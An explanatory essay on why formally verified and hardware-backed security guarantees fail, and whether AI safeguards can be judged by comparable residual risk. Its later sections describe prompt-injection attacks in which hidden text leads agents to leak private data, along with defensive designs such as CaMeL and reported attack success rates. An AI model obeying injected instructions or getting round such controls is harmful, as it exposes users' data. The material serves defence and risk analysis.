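# How often supposedly absolute security guarantees fail in practice

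## What a security guarantee promises and how it can fail

A security guarantee is a claim that a computer system will always or never do a particular thing. The maker of an operating system may guarantee that one program can never read another's memory, and a chip designer may guarantee that a secret key never leaves the chip. People tend to call a guarantee absolute when it rests on a mathematical proof, on software that behaves the same way every time, or on hardware that blocks the forbidden action whatever the software does.

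Written in full, every such guarantee has the form "if these assumptions hold, then this property holds", but a sales brochure can easily leave out the assumptions stated in the technical paper. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) calls it a cause for serious concern when manufacturers use verification to advertise the reliability of a critical system.

How often do supposedly absolute guarantees fail in practice, and why? And is the risk that remains in systems with such guarantees a fair bar for AI safeguards, the measures meant to stop an AI system from causing harm or people from misusing it? According to the comparable-risk argument, these safeguards are acceptable once their remaining risk matches that of systems society already relies on.

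Residual risk is the chance and size of the harm that remain after all safeguards are in place. NIST, the US standards agency, has a similar definition in its glossary entry *residual risk*, which describes it as the portion of risk remaining after security measures.

### Specifications, proofs and what lies outside them

A specification states precisely what a system must or must never do, and the system is proved or tested against it. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems (Extended Version)* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function that computes square roots. The precondition is that the input *x* is zero or more. The postcondition is that the result is also zero or more, and that its square differs from *x* by no more than a stated tolerance. The caller must satisfy the precondition, so if the input is −4, the specification permits any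 result.

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program or design meets its specification. The proof covers every input that satisfies the precondition, while testing shows only how the program behaves on the inputs chosen for the test.

A security guarantee applies only under its stated conditions, as a very short function shows. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verified encryption code for Microsoft, and one step of that code replaces a number by its remainder on division by 3,329. Division is slow, so the function uses two multiplications, a shift and a subtraction instead. The theorem guarantees, in effect, that if the input is less than 6,658 (twice 3,329), the function finishes without crashing and returns the correct remainder. If a programmer passes in 7,000, the function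 happens to return the correct answer, 342, but the theorem doesn't cover that input.

A proof checker is a program that decides whether a formal proof is valid. Ho and colleagues use one called Lean, and they let AI agents write most of the proofs. Lean rejects invalid proofs, so nobody has to trust a proof's author. But as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, not that it is the statement somebody meant to prove. Ho and colleagues therefore leave three questions to human reviewers: whether the specification is right, whether the properties are the right ones to prove about the code, and what the proof assumes.

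A guarantee always depends on many things that must work correctly but that its proof does not cover. Together, these make up the trusted computing base. Rushby introduced the term in 1981, according to *QED at Large* (2020), and usage varies. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* includes all the mechanisms that enforce a security policy, proved or not. People who verify software usually mean only the unproved part, as in *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), and that is the meaning here. The word "trusted" is a little misleading, because a component gets the label when the guarantee depends on it, whether or not anyone has good grounds for confidence in it.

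The verification boundary is the line between code that a proof covers and code that people trust without one. In the work of Ho and colleagues, the encryption code lies inside the boundary. The compiler, the tools that translate the code into Lean's language, and the core of Lean itself lie outside it. Some properties of the encryption code also lie outside. The programmers wrote it in a style meant to keep its running time from depending on secret data, since an eavesdropper who measured that time could otherwise learn something about the data. But they proved only that the code computes the right answers, so checking for timing leaks requires other kinds of testing.

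Determinism is a different and weaker assurance. A deterministic system gives the same output whenever it gets the same input in the same state, but that output can be wrong, as with a calculator that always answers 5 to 2 + 2. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues observe in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* that most of the faults left in large programs depend on complicated combinations of internal state and outside requests that occur rarely and are hard to reproduce. A deterministic program with such a fault can therefore seem to its users to fail at random.

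### One program, from specification to memory

*Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (Lööw, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) follows a word-counting program through nearly every layer of a computer and joins the proofs into a single theorem, which makes the assumptions at each layer unusually easy to see.

The specification is at the top, and it defines the word count as the number of pieces left after splitting the text at its spaces. It depends on this being what the user means by a word.

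The source code, which is the program as a person writes it, comes next. Lööw and colleagues proved that their source code finishes and prints the number the specification requires. That proof needs a mathematical definition of the programming language and a model of the files and input the program will meet. If either is wrong, the proof is about a slightly different program from the one that runs.

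A compiler then translates the source code into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor executes. Most software depends on the compiler doing this correctly. Lööw and colleagues used a compiler proved to produce machine code that does what the source code does, except that it may run out of memory and stop early. Using a verified compiler still requires trust in other things. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) lists them for an earlier compiler: the definitions of the source and target languages, the tools that built the compiler, and the proof checker.

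On an ordinary computer the operating system comes next. It loads the program, passes it the text, and keeps other programs out of the program's memory. Lööw and colleagues left this layer out and supplied small verified routines for input and output instead. seL4 is a verified kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Its developers list what they take for granted in *What the Proofs Assume*. For Arm processors, the list includes about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code, about 1,200 lines that run at start-up, and the behaviour of devices such as network cards. Some of these devices can write to memory without going through the processor, so they could overwrite the kernel. The proof assumes that none does.

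The word-count program's machine code ran on a simple processor that Lööw and colleagues designed for the purpose, with a proof that its circuit carries out each instruction as defined. The proof covers the circuit as described in a hardware design language. Other software must still turn that description into a chip, and the chip must behave as described. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* makes the general point that verification relates two mathematical models, one of the device and one of its designers' intentions, and does not cover the physical device itself.

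Memory is the lowest layer, and every layer above it depends on a stored value staying the same until the program changes it. This is an unproven premise of the theorem about the word-count program.

The theorem is about as strong a guarantee as anyone has for a small program, but it holds only under three conditions: the text is no longer than about 5 megabytes, the program and the text are correctly in memory at the start, and memory and the processor's other surroundings behave as modelled. Under those conditions, the machine will eventually halt after printing the correct count, or possibly only the first part of the correct output if it runs out of memory. It signals success only when the output is complete.

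The interfaces between layers need as much care as the layers themselves. Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021), in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, point out that bugs arise when the developers of neighbouring layers make subtly different assumptions. One team might write a program that needs memory to start blank, while another writes a loader that doesn't clear it. Each piece could be proved correct on its own, but proving both against the same model of the interface exposes the mismatch.

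### Three ways to fail

The first way a guarantee can fail is that the specification describes the wrong thing. Avižienis and colleagues say a service fails when it departs from its specification, but also when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Given a page of Chinese, which has no spaces between words, the word-count program will report far too few words while meeting its specification exactly. *Trusting Computations* (2012) describes a function meant to produce random numbers that satisfies its formal specification but returns the same number every time. No proof checker can catch this, since the proof is valid. The developers of seL4 still test code they have already verified, partly to find out whether the specification matches what they intended.

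A guarantee can also fail because an assumption is false, even when the specification and proof are correct. For example, the text may be 6 megabytes long, or a cosmic ray may flip a bit in memory. Sometimes developers know from the outset that an assumption is false. seL4's proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could travel. The developers state that it does not, and that the conclusion therefore holds only for the channels in the model. Two well-known hardware problems can violate assumptions of this kind. In Rowhammer, heavy use of some memory cells disturbs their neighbours. In speculative execution, a processor works ahead on a guess and can leave traces of secret data behind.

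The remaining way a guarantee can fail is through a faulty tool or component. The compiler may mistranslate a line, or a library function that the verification did not cover may contain an ordinary bug. The proof checker may have a soundness bug, a flaw that makes a checker accept something false or unsafe, and then the "proof" may prove nothing. A checker is also a program, and *Metamath Zero* (2019) traces what it depends on, from its own compiler down to the operating system, firmware and hardware. The Lean Language Reference recommends running several independently written checkers on the same proof when the stakes are high. It also lists the assumptions that remain, including that no single bug affects all the checkers. When one defect makes many copies or layers of protection fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

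The line between a false assumption and a faulty component is partly a convention, because "the compiler works" is itself an assumption. A workable rule is to call the component faulty if a tool or part needs repair, and the assumption false if every part works as designed but the surroundings differed from the model.

Whatever its cause, a defect may go unnoticed for years. A latent flaw, which Avižienis and colleagues call a dormant fault, is present in a system but does no harm until something triggers it. How much latent flaws matter depends on who is looking for them. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020), a computer-checked proof in mathematics, does not require its trusted base to be free of bugs, because only a bug triggered during that one check could spoil the result. That reasoning is sensible for a mathematician who runs the check once, but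 much less reassuring for a system on the open internet, where attackers can spend months searching for an input that triggers a flaw.

### Four quantities called a failure rate

People use the phrase "failure rate" for at least four different things. The examples in the table are invented.

| Quantity | What somebody counts | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found per system studied | Defects that turn up when people examine a set of systems | Researchers examine 20 verified programs and find 10 flaws: 0.5 per program |
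| Failures per device or per hour | Breakdowns during operation | 10,000 memory modules run for a year and 4 fail: about 46 failures per billion hours |
| Successes per attack attempt | Attacks of a stated kind that get past a safeguard on one try | Testers send a chatbot 1,000 forbidden requests in disguise and 3 get through: 0.3% |
| Harmful incidents per year | Events in which somebody suffered harm | 500 hospitals use the same records system, and 2 of them leak patient data in a year |

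A count of flaws depends heavily on how hard people looked, and it may include latent flaws that never hurt anybody. It also doesn't give the probability of failure on a given day. For this reason, *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) strictly separates the probability that a system fails on a randomly chosen demand from the probability that it is not perfect, where "perfect" means that it will never fail however long it runs. A program with a 1% chance of containing a critical flaw might fail once in a million uses, on every use, or never.

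The difference affects whether the probabilities can be multiplied. Littlewood and Rushby consider a reactor with two shutdown systems, either of which is enough. If each fails on one demand in a thousand, multiplying to get one in a million is wrong, because a demand that one system fails on is likely to be hard for the other too. But if the second system is so simple that engineers can put the chance that it is imperfect at one in a hundred, they can multiply that by the first system's failure rate, provided both figures are known. The chance that both systems fail on a given demand is then at most one in 100,000.

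Failures per hour is a suitable measure for parts that wear out or break by chance. Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* defines FIT (failures in time), the measure chip makers use, as the number of units failing per billion operating hours. Safety engineers keep failures per hour separate from failures per demand. According to Analog Devices' *Know Your Safety Application Notes*, the strictest level of the industrial standard IEC 61508 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours for equipment in continuous or frequent use, and fewer than one per 10,000 demands for equipment that rarely has to act.

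The per-attempt failure rate, meaning the share of attack attempts that succeed, is the figure most easily misread, because even a low rate can give an attacker a high chance of success over many attempts. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers may do better, since they can learn from each refusal and reuse whatever works. Attempts are also not independent in a deterministic system, where an attack that works once works again whenever the system is in the same state.

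The number of incidents per year comes closest to what the public cares about, but it depends on how many people use the system, how many attack it, and how many victims notice and report the harm. A low count may reflect a strong safeguard or a lack of interest among attackers. Residual risk includes the size of the harm, but none of the four figures does. The two leaks in the hospital example could be two misdirected appointment letters or the complete records of a million patients.

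## The case for holding AI safeguards to the same residual risk as other systems

Even the word-counting program, with a proof behind nearly every layer, comes with conditions. The comparable-risk argument starts from that fact and ends with a rule for AI. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No system in use is free of residual risk.
2. Society accepts the residual risk of systems whose security rests on proofs, deterministic software or hardware.
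3. Like risks deserve like treatment.
4. AI safeguards that bring residual risk down to a comparable level are therefore acceptable.

The first premise is hard to deny, and safety engineers already work on that basis. The industrial standard IEC 61508 sets failure limits that are low but not zero. ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles, sets out measures to reduce the risk from malfunctions to an acceptable level.

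The second premise combines a fact, that millions of people use computers with known kinds of flaw, with a judgement, that they have accepted the risk. Whether they have accepted it depends on what they knew and what else they could have bought. The third premise, which seems fair, depends on what makes two risks "like" each other. If only the chance and size of the harm count, two risks that match on both are alike. They may not be if it also matters who suffers the harm, whether those people agreed to the risk, and whether somebody is trying to cause the harm.

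The weak version of this argument is that the mere possibility of failure is no reason to reject an AI safeguard. It needs little more than the first premise. The strong version, which needs all three premises, is that nobody has grounds to ask for more safety once the remaining risk is no worse than that of systems people already rely on.

Suppose a hospital wants to replace the program that sorts its email with an AI assistant. The old program misdirected about two patient letters a year, and tests suggest that the assistant, with its safeguards, will do the same. On the weak version, those two letters alone don't rule out the assistant. On the strong version, the hospital may install it without further safeguards, even if a cheap extra check would catch both letters. On an intermediate version, the assistant must at least match the old program, and the hospital may still have to do better.

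### Building with unreliable iron

*The Economist* argued for engineering around imperfect AI in September 2025. Its article was about the "lethal trifecta", software developer Simon Willison's name for an AI system that can see private data, reads text from outsiders and can send information out. An outsider's text can trick such a system into leaking the data. Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, quotes the article's central passage, about builders in Victorian England who could not be sure of their iron because it was often substandard through incompetence or fraud. So "engineers erred on the side of caution, overbuilding to incorporate redundancy into their creations", and what they built has lasted.

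The article contrasts them with programmers, who learn to see a security hole as a mistake that is gone once fixed. AI engineers pick up the same habit and often act as if more training data or a cleverer system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) would solve the problem.

The analogy is useful but limited. An engineer who needs a beam to carry 10 tonnes, and who suspects that some of the iron has only half its proper strength, can specify a beam that would carry 20 tonnes if the iron were sound. The engineer doesn't need to find out which beams are bad. A language model's quality is also uncertain, because nobody has a precise specification of a harmless reply against which to prove the model safe. The AI counterpart of a stronger beam might be a second check on the model's output, or tight limits on what the model can do if an attack on it succeeds.

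This is the weak version of the argument. The Victorian builders made their bridges stronger than they expected to need, without asking whether the remaining risk matched other risks the public accepted. The passage also gives no level of risk at which an AI engineer may stop adding safeguards. Willison mostly agrees that software built on language models needs tolerances and redundancy, but he rejects that approach for security, where an attacker will look for whatever gap remains.

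Few people have argued in print for applying the strong version of this position to AI. Its best support comes from transport, where regulators have had to write down how safe a new system must be.

### At least as safe as what came before

Railway engineers know the rule as GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". Global Railway Review, a trade publication, describes it as comparing a new system with an equivalent reference system. In France, a decree of May 2003 made a version called GAME ("overall at least equivalent") mandatory for urban guided transport, which includes metros and trams, according to a guide from STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport. The rule is now in a 2017 decree, and STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) explains how to apply it to urban systems and secondary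 railways.

French law has since extended the rule from railways to automated road transport, which makes it a closer precedent for AI. STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) covers driverless services for passengers and freight. Overall safety for users, staff and third parties must at least equal the existing level or that of comparable systems.

The word "overall" lets developers offset a weakness in one part of the system with a strength in another, or with an operating rule, if they can justify the exchange. But they may not take credit for accidents avoided because passengers switch from ordinary road transport to the new service.

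Developers have three ways to show that they have dealt with a hazard. Where a regulation or recognised technical standard exists, they follow it. Where none does, they can compare their system with one already in service, but they must list every difference between the two, justify the claim that the list is complete, and show that no difference reduces safety. If there is no suitable system to compare with, as may happen with a new kind of design, they must carry out a detailed risk analysis.

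The reference system must have run for at least two years with a good record. It must be of the same type as the new system and comparable in what it does and how people operate it, though developers may adapt components from other kinds of transport if an approved assessor agrees. Developers must also take account of improvements in good practice since the reference was designed. Under STRMTG's rules, showing that a new system is as safe as an unsatisfactory old one is not enough to get permission to run it.

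So there is a precedent for treating equivalence as enough, but it fits the comparable-risk argument badly. A verified operating-system kernel and a language model's refusal training are different types of thing and do different jobs. Under the French conditions, the natural reference for the hospital's assistant is the email program it replaces. An AI system that does something no earlier system did would have no reference, so its developers would have to analyse its risks directly. The guide also excludes vandalism and cybersecurity, and developers analyse cybersecurity separately. The precedent therefore concerns accidents, whereas many AI safeguards exist to stop people who are trying to get past them.

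The main alternative is to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Is it safe enough* (van Veen, 2014), a railway safety conference paper, explains this with a risk matrix, a coloured grid with the likelihood of an event along one axis. Green squares mark acceptable risks and red squares unacceptable ones. For the yellow squares in between, engineers consider what they could reasonably do to reduce the risk, and the cost should not usually outweigh the gain in safety. van Veen considers it a weakness that the people who use such grids choose the values along the axes. Two companies could therefore put the same risk in squares of different colours.

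The two rules can give opposite results for the hospital's assistant. Under GAMAB it passes, because it misdirects two letters a year, the same number as the old program. Under ALARP it fails if a check costing a few hundred pounds would catch both letters and the hospital hasn't added it. But if the old program had never misdirected a letter and the assistant would misdirect one every ten years, GAMAB would reject the assistant, while ALARP might accept it if preventing that one letter were very expensive.

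ALARP is thus compatible with the weak version of the comparable-risk argument but not the strong one, because a developer who has matched the old risk must still make any improvement that is worth its cost. GAMAB comes closer to the strong version, although its standard gets stricter as good practice improves. Railway regulators also use fixed limits. Global Railway Review describes European design targets that set maximum failure rates for purely technical faults with critical or catastrophic consequences. A fixed limit can be applied without a reference system, but someone has to choose the number.

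### From accepted to acceptable

An influential argument for using the risks people already live with as a standard comes from *Social benefit versus technological risk*, a 1969 paper by the American engineer Chauncey Starr. Starr wanted to measure how much benefit society demands in return for accidental deaths from technology. He argued that society had reached acceptable balances between benefit and harm by trial, error and correction, so historical figures for deaths and benefits should reveal those balances.

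When people adopt a technology and some of them die from it, the public complains, and manufacturers and regulators make changes until reducing the risk further no longer seems worthwhile. On this view, the level at which the risk settles is evidence of what society finds acceptable. If the risk from flaws in processors and operating systems has settled in the same way after decades of repairs, AI developers could use that residual risk as a target.

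Starr treated the record as an imperfect guide. Authorities or dogma can affect what involuntary risks the public accepts. The method also started with deaths alone, leaving out injuries and other losses. The mathematical relationships it produced between risk and benefit are very sensitive to the assumptions and to how the data are handled.

Trial and error also works only when people can see the errors. *Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson, 2000) shows how easily people can miss them. Suppose 1,000 people are exposed to each of two chemicals. The first causes a rare liver cancer in 0.5% of them, and since almost nobody else gets that disease, doctors can identify all five victims. The second raises the rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%. That also adds five cases, but nobody would notice a rise from 100 to 105 because it is well within chance variation. Society might ban the first chemical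 and go on using the second for decades without ever accepting its risk. Data theft can be like the second chemical. A person whose password turns up for sale may never learn whether it leaked through a flaw in a processor, a careless employee or a fake login page.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested whether people consider the risks that society accepts to be acceptable. Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the present risk, the benefit and the acceptable level of risk for each of 30 activities and technologies. They generally thought the present risks were too high. Their ratings of present risk also had little systematic connection with their ratings of benefit, although one would expect a connection if society had already traded risk against benefit. The connection appeared only when the researchers adjusted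 the risks to the levels that participants called acceptable.

The participants were therefore living with risks that they did not consider acceptable. Seventy-six members of one organisation do not represent a whole country, and it is easy to call a risk too high on a questionnaire when somebody else would pay to reduce it. Still, the result is some evidence against the second premise. Somebody who buys a laptop with a processor that can leak data may not consider that risk acceptable, but may have found no laptop without it.

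The same study bears on the third premise. Participants also rated nine qualities of each risk, and two dimensions underlying these ratings helped predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. So people may treat two equally deadly technologies differently for reasons other than a mistaken belief about how deadly they are. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) considered these qualitative and emotional dimensions important enough to repeat the study, with minimal changes, almost four decades later.

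### Which risks are alternatives

Another objection applies even if society has accepted the older risk. In *Fallacies of risk*, Hansson (2004) lists ten bad arguments that are common in public debate. The first is the "sheer size fallacy", the argument that people should accept Y because it is a smaller risk than X, which they accept. One example is telling somebody to accept exposure to a chemical because lightning is more dangerous. Curry (2013) reprints the passage in a blog post of the same name. The strong version of the comparable-risk argument has almost exactly this form.

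Hansson objects that nobody gets to choose between the chemical and the lightning. Comparing risks can settle a decision only if they come from alternatives in that decision, so a pesticide's risks should be compared with those of other pesticides, or of growing the crop without one. People also accept a risk together with its benefits, and an option with a larger risk may be much better overall.

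The hospital will run its computers on imperfect processors and memory chips whether or not it installs the assistant, so the assistant's risk adds to theirs. The real alternatives to the assistant are the old program, a clerk, or perhaps sending fewer letters. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other national agencies take a similar approach in their guidance on AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as answering questions. They advise organisations to consider all the options for repetitive tasks, including cutting low-value work, because the alternatives may carry less risk than an agent.

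A defender of the argument can reply that the older system is sometimes a real alternative. If a company can protect its payroll files either with fixed access rules or with an AI classifier that judges each request, it should compare their residual risks. The defender can also reply that the comparison tests consistency, since anyone who trusts a processor that sometimes fails but rejects AI safeguards because they sometimes fail should explain why. That's a reasonable demand, but it establishes only the weak version of the argument. The explanation might be that the processor fails less often, that its failures do less damage, or that there is no way to do without it.

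Holding every technology to a single safety standard could save more lives for the same money, by moving spending to the hazards where each pound saves the most lives. Hansson calls the idea of deciding all safety measures by the same standards a technocratic dream, because risks in medicine, workplaces and transport are bound up with other decisions in those fields. The objection is strongest where one group benefits and another bears the risk. A polluting factory may bring a country wealth that outweighs the harm to health, yet the people next door bear all of that harm and get only a small share of the money. Hansson therefore wants reasons for exposing a particular person to a risk, in addition to reasons for thinking that the total benefit outweighs the total harm.

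The acceptable level of risk for AI could be higher or lower than for other systems, depending on whether the people exposed to the risk agreed to it and benefit from it. A novelist who uses a chatbot knowing that it sometimes produces offensive text has agreed to the risk and gets the benefit. A patient whose letter an AI system sends to a stranger has not agreed to the risk, and any savings may go to the hospital.

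## The case for limits enforced by design and the case for a bar set by the harm

The hospital's AI assistant was expected to misdirect two letters a year by accident. It could do far more harm if an outsider hid instructions in an email and the assistant followed them, which security researchers call prompt injection. Tests on ordinary mail are little help in estimating how often such an attack would work.

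One objection to the strong version of the comparable-risk argument is that protection against such people needs limits that hold no matter what they try. Another is that the tolerable risk depends on how much harm a failure could do, regardless of how safe other systems are.

### When 99% is a failing grade

The first objection, as Willison puts it, is that 99% is a failing grade in application security. A filter that stops 99 of every 100 bad inputs may work very well against accidents, but attackers deliberately look for the inputs it misses.

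Willison (2025) rejects the common argument that a 99% fix is still worth having because no security fix works 100% of the time, and gives SQL injection as the counterexample. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the database may treat part of that text as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command. If a programmer makes a mistake in applying the method, somebody can report it and the programmer can fix it, which restores complete protection.

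Willison's claim is consistent with the argument's first premise, that no system in use is free of residual risk. The claim is about a fix that programmers have applied correctly, and across thousands of websites some will fail to do so. This risk differs in kind from a trained classifier's. A forgotten query is a defect in a particular line of code, but when a classifier misses a malicious email, there may be no such line to correct, and retraining it on that email doesn't guarantee that it will catch the next one.

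Zenity Labs' *Why Aren’t We Making Any Progress In Security From AI* similarly distinguishes "hard boundaries", which software enforces and which fail through bugs, from "soft boundaries", which depend on what a model has learned. According to the post, there will always be a counterexample to a soft boundary, though this is a prediction from experience, not a theorem. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) are more careful in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees as long as the agents and their defences both depend on the current class of language models. They add that image-recognition researchers have worked for over a decade on inputs designed to fool their systems, without solving the problem.

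### Limits outside the model

The simplest design limit is to remove a permission. Taking away any one part of the "lethal trifecta" prevents that kind of data theft, and Willison thinks the easiest part to remove is generally the means of sending information out. If the hospital's assistant can't send anything outside the hospital, it can't send a patient's record to a stranger, however badly an attacker has misled it. This assumes the designers have found every way the assistant could send information out.

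Designers can also leave the permissions in place and restrict what untrusted text can influence. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read such text, the text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs, which differ in how much freedom they leave the agent:

- The strictest lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. The hospital's assistant could forward a message to radiology, to billing or to a clerk, and do nothing else.
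- Another makes the agent fix its plan before it reads anything from outside. Asked to email today's schedule to the boss, it commits to reading the calendar and sending one message to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step, but it can change what the message says.
- A third uses a separate, powerless model to read each document. If the task is to collect invoices, that model answers only yes or no for each file, so the worst a malicious file can do is pass itself off as an invoice.

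CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, takes this approach further. It uses two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted text but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each action against fixed rules.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, works through a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder. In CaMeL, one model writes a program that fetches the email, has a second model extract the address, and sends the reminder. An attacker who wrote the email might get the second model to return the wrong address. Willison's own earlier design, which also used two models, had no defence against this. CaMeL labels the address as untrusted because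 it came from the email. The rule for sending mail requires a trusted recipient, so the software asks the user to approve the address before sending, unless it is already known. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the system, rules of this kind can block some unsafe actions even if an attacker has corrupted the model's plan.

AgentDojo is the usual test of how much usefulness agents lose to limits enforced by design. It is a collection of tasks for agents that use tools, with attacks planted in some of the material they read. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system, according to the summary in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026).

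A later paper on a rival system, *SecureClaw* (2026), tested an adapted copy of CaMeL's published code against 629 attacks, and none succeeded. But CaMeL finished only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%), while SecureClaw finished 59. Rivals have little reason to tune a competitor's system well, so 30% may be too low. Still, the gap between 77% and 30% suggests that the share of tasks CaMeL finishes depends heavily on the model, the rules and the set-up.

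*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports another set of reruns, which tested CaMeL with and without its rules. With the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but again completed far fewer tasks. Without the rules, splitting the work between two models evidently did little to stop those attacks.

CaMeL's original evaluation recorded two successful attacks, and *The LLMbda Calculus* traces the cause of each. In one, the scoring software counted the attack as successful because the agent had quoted hotel reviews word for word. In the other, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as a document directed, and the attacker controlled the document. CaMeL's developers had placed such cases outside the threats it was meant to stop. A rule about where data came from can't determine whether the user was wise to trust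 the document, so this is a limit of the specification, much like the word counter's trouble with Chinese.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) finds that when agents delegate work to one another, protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the group. Malicious text that one agent reads can still influence what another does. Erbsen and colleagues gave the same warning about layers of hardware and software.

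Limits enforced by design also depend on people, who have to write the rules and keep them up to date. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users who face constant requests for approval may start approving everything. Companies may also drop a limit because customers want a more capable product. Zenity Labs lists several limits that companies had already dropped, including Microsoft's practice of removing links generated by its Copilot assistant and Anthropic's early reluctance to let its Claude models browse the web.

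Limits enforced by design mostly govern actions. A chatbot can give a patient a dangerous answer about a dose without using a tool or breaking any rule about where data may go. A guarantee against that kind of harm would have to cover the effects of an AI system's output on the world.

### Guarantees about the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees of that kind. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

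Their main reason is that testing can miss serious faults, especially when people are trying to cause them. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release. They also cite the history of bridges. *The Economist* admired Victorian builders who overbuilt, but others did not overbuild enough, and about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had better theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

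The guarantee need not assume a perfect world model. If the model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at any one step, and the proof covers *n* steps, Dalrymple and colleagues put the probability that the system stays safe in the real world at no less than (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*. When *ε* is one in a million, this lower bound is about 99% after 10,000 steps but about 37% after a million, so even a very good model supports a strong guarantee only for a limited time. Somebody also has to justify the value of *ε*, because the proof can't supply it.

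Andrew Dickson, a critic of the programme, doubts that anyone can build good enough models for the threats that matter most. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its landing software was free of certain design errors, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that the software would keep working if a transistor was defective. Nora Ammann, who worked on the original proposal, replies to Dickson's main objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

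Dickson expects the difficulty to be much worse for biology and human behaviour. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine will never produce anything harmful would require a model of what DNA sequences do in human bodies and accurate initial data about those bodies. Even with a valid proof, a buyer would need to know that their machine was the one the proof described. Zac Hatfield-Dodds is equally sceptical in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and says that one proposal of this kind would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

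Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can support a safety proof without predicting the exact temperature. Similarly, one could show that a virus is harmless to people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a whole infection. This test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, but that kind of error is safe. If the world departs from the model, a monitor can detect the difference and hand control to a simpler backup system.

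This answers the complaint about precision better than the complaint about completeness. A cautious model is safe only if it includes every route by which the harm could happen, and Dickson argues that nobody knows all the routes in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. This is a real advantage because people can inspect written assumptions, but those assumptions may still be false.

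The two sides disagree less about where such guarantees could work. Ammann recommends the approach for systems that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be specified formally. Dickson accepts that AI can help with proofs but expects modelling and specification to remain the hard part. This is consistent with AI agents now writing most of the proofs in some projects, such as Ho and colleagues' encryption code.

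The programme has since scaled back its aims for AI itself and expanded those for software. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds a version of it called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple, who then directed that version, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that a dedicated team to train specialised ones looked much less valuable. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million had moved from that work to tools for modelling and verification. Another hope in the original plan was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely, and the programme is starting with cybersecurity.

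In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said that the aim was never to prove a particular AI safe. Engineers would treat an unsafe AI "kind of like uranium" and keep it in a containment vessel, letting out only the software or small neural networks it produced with proofs attached. This brings the programme closer to CaMeL, which also leaves the large model untrusted and checks its output.

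### A bar that falls as the harm grows

Dalrymple and colleagues also want the safety specification to include society's limits on risk, ideally chosen by public deliberation. A limit could set a maximum annual frequency for events of a given size. The second objection to the strong version rests on the same idea. If a failure could kill thousands of people, it hardly matters that it is no more likely than a leak from a processor.

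Civil aviation has worked this way for decades. European and American regulators classify failures of a large aeroplane's systems by their consequences. They allow a "major" failure, which noticeably reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" failure, which could seriously injure or kill a few of those on board, is allowed about once in 10 million hours. A "catastrophic" failure, which would probably destroy the aeroplane and kill many people, is allowed about once in a billion hours.

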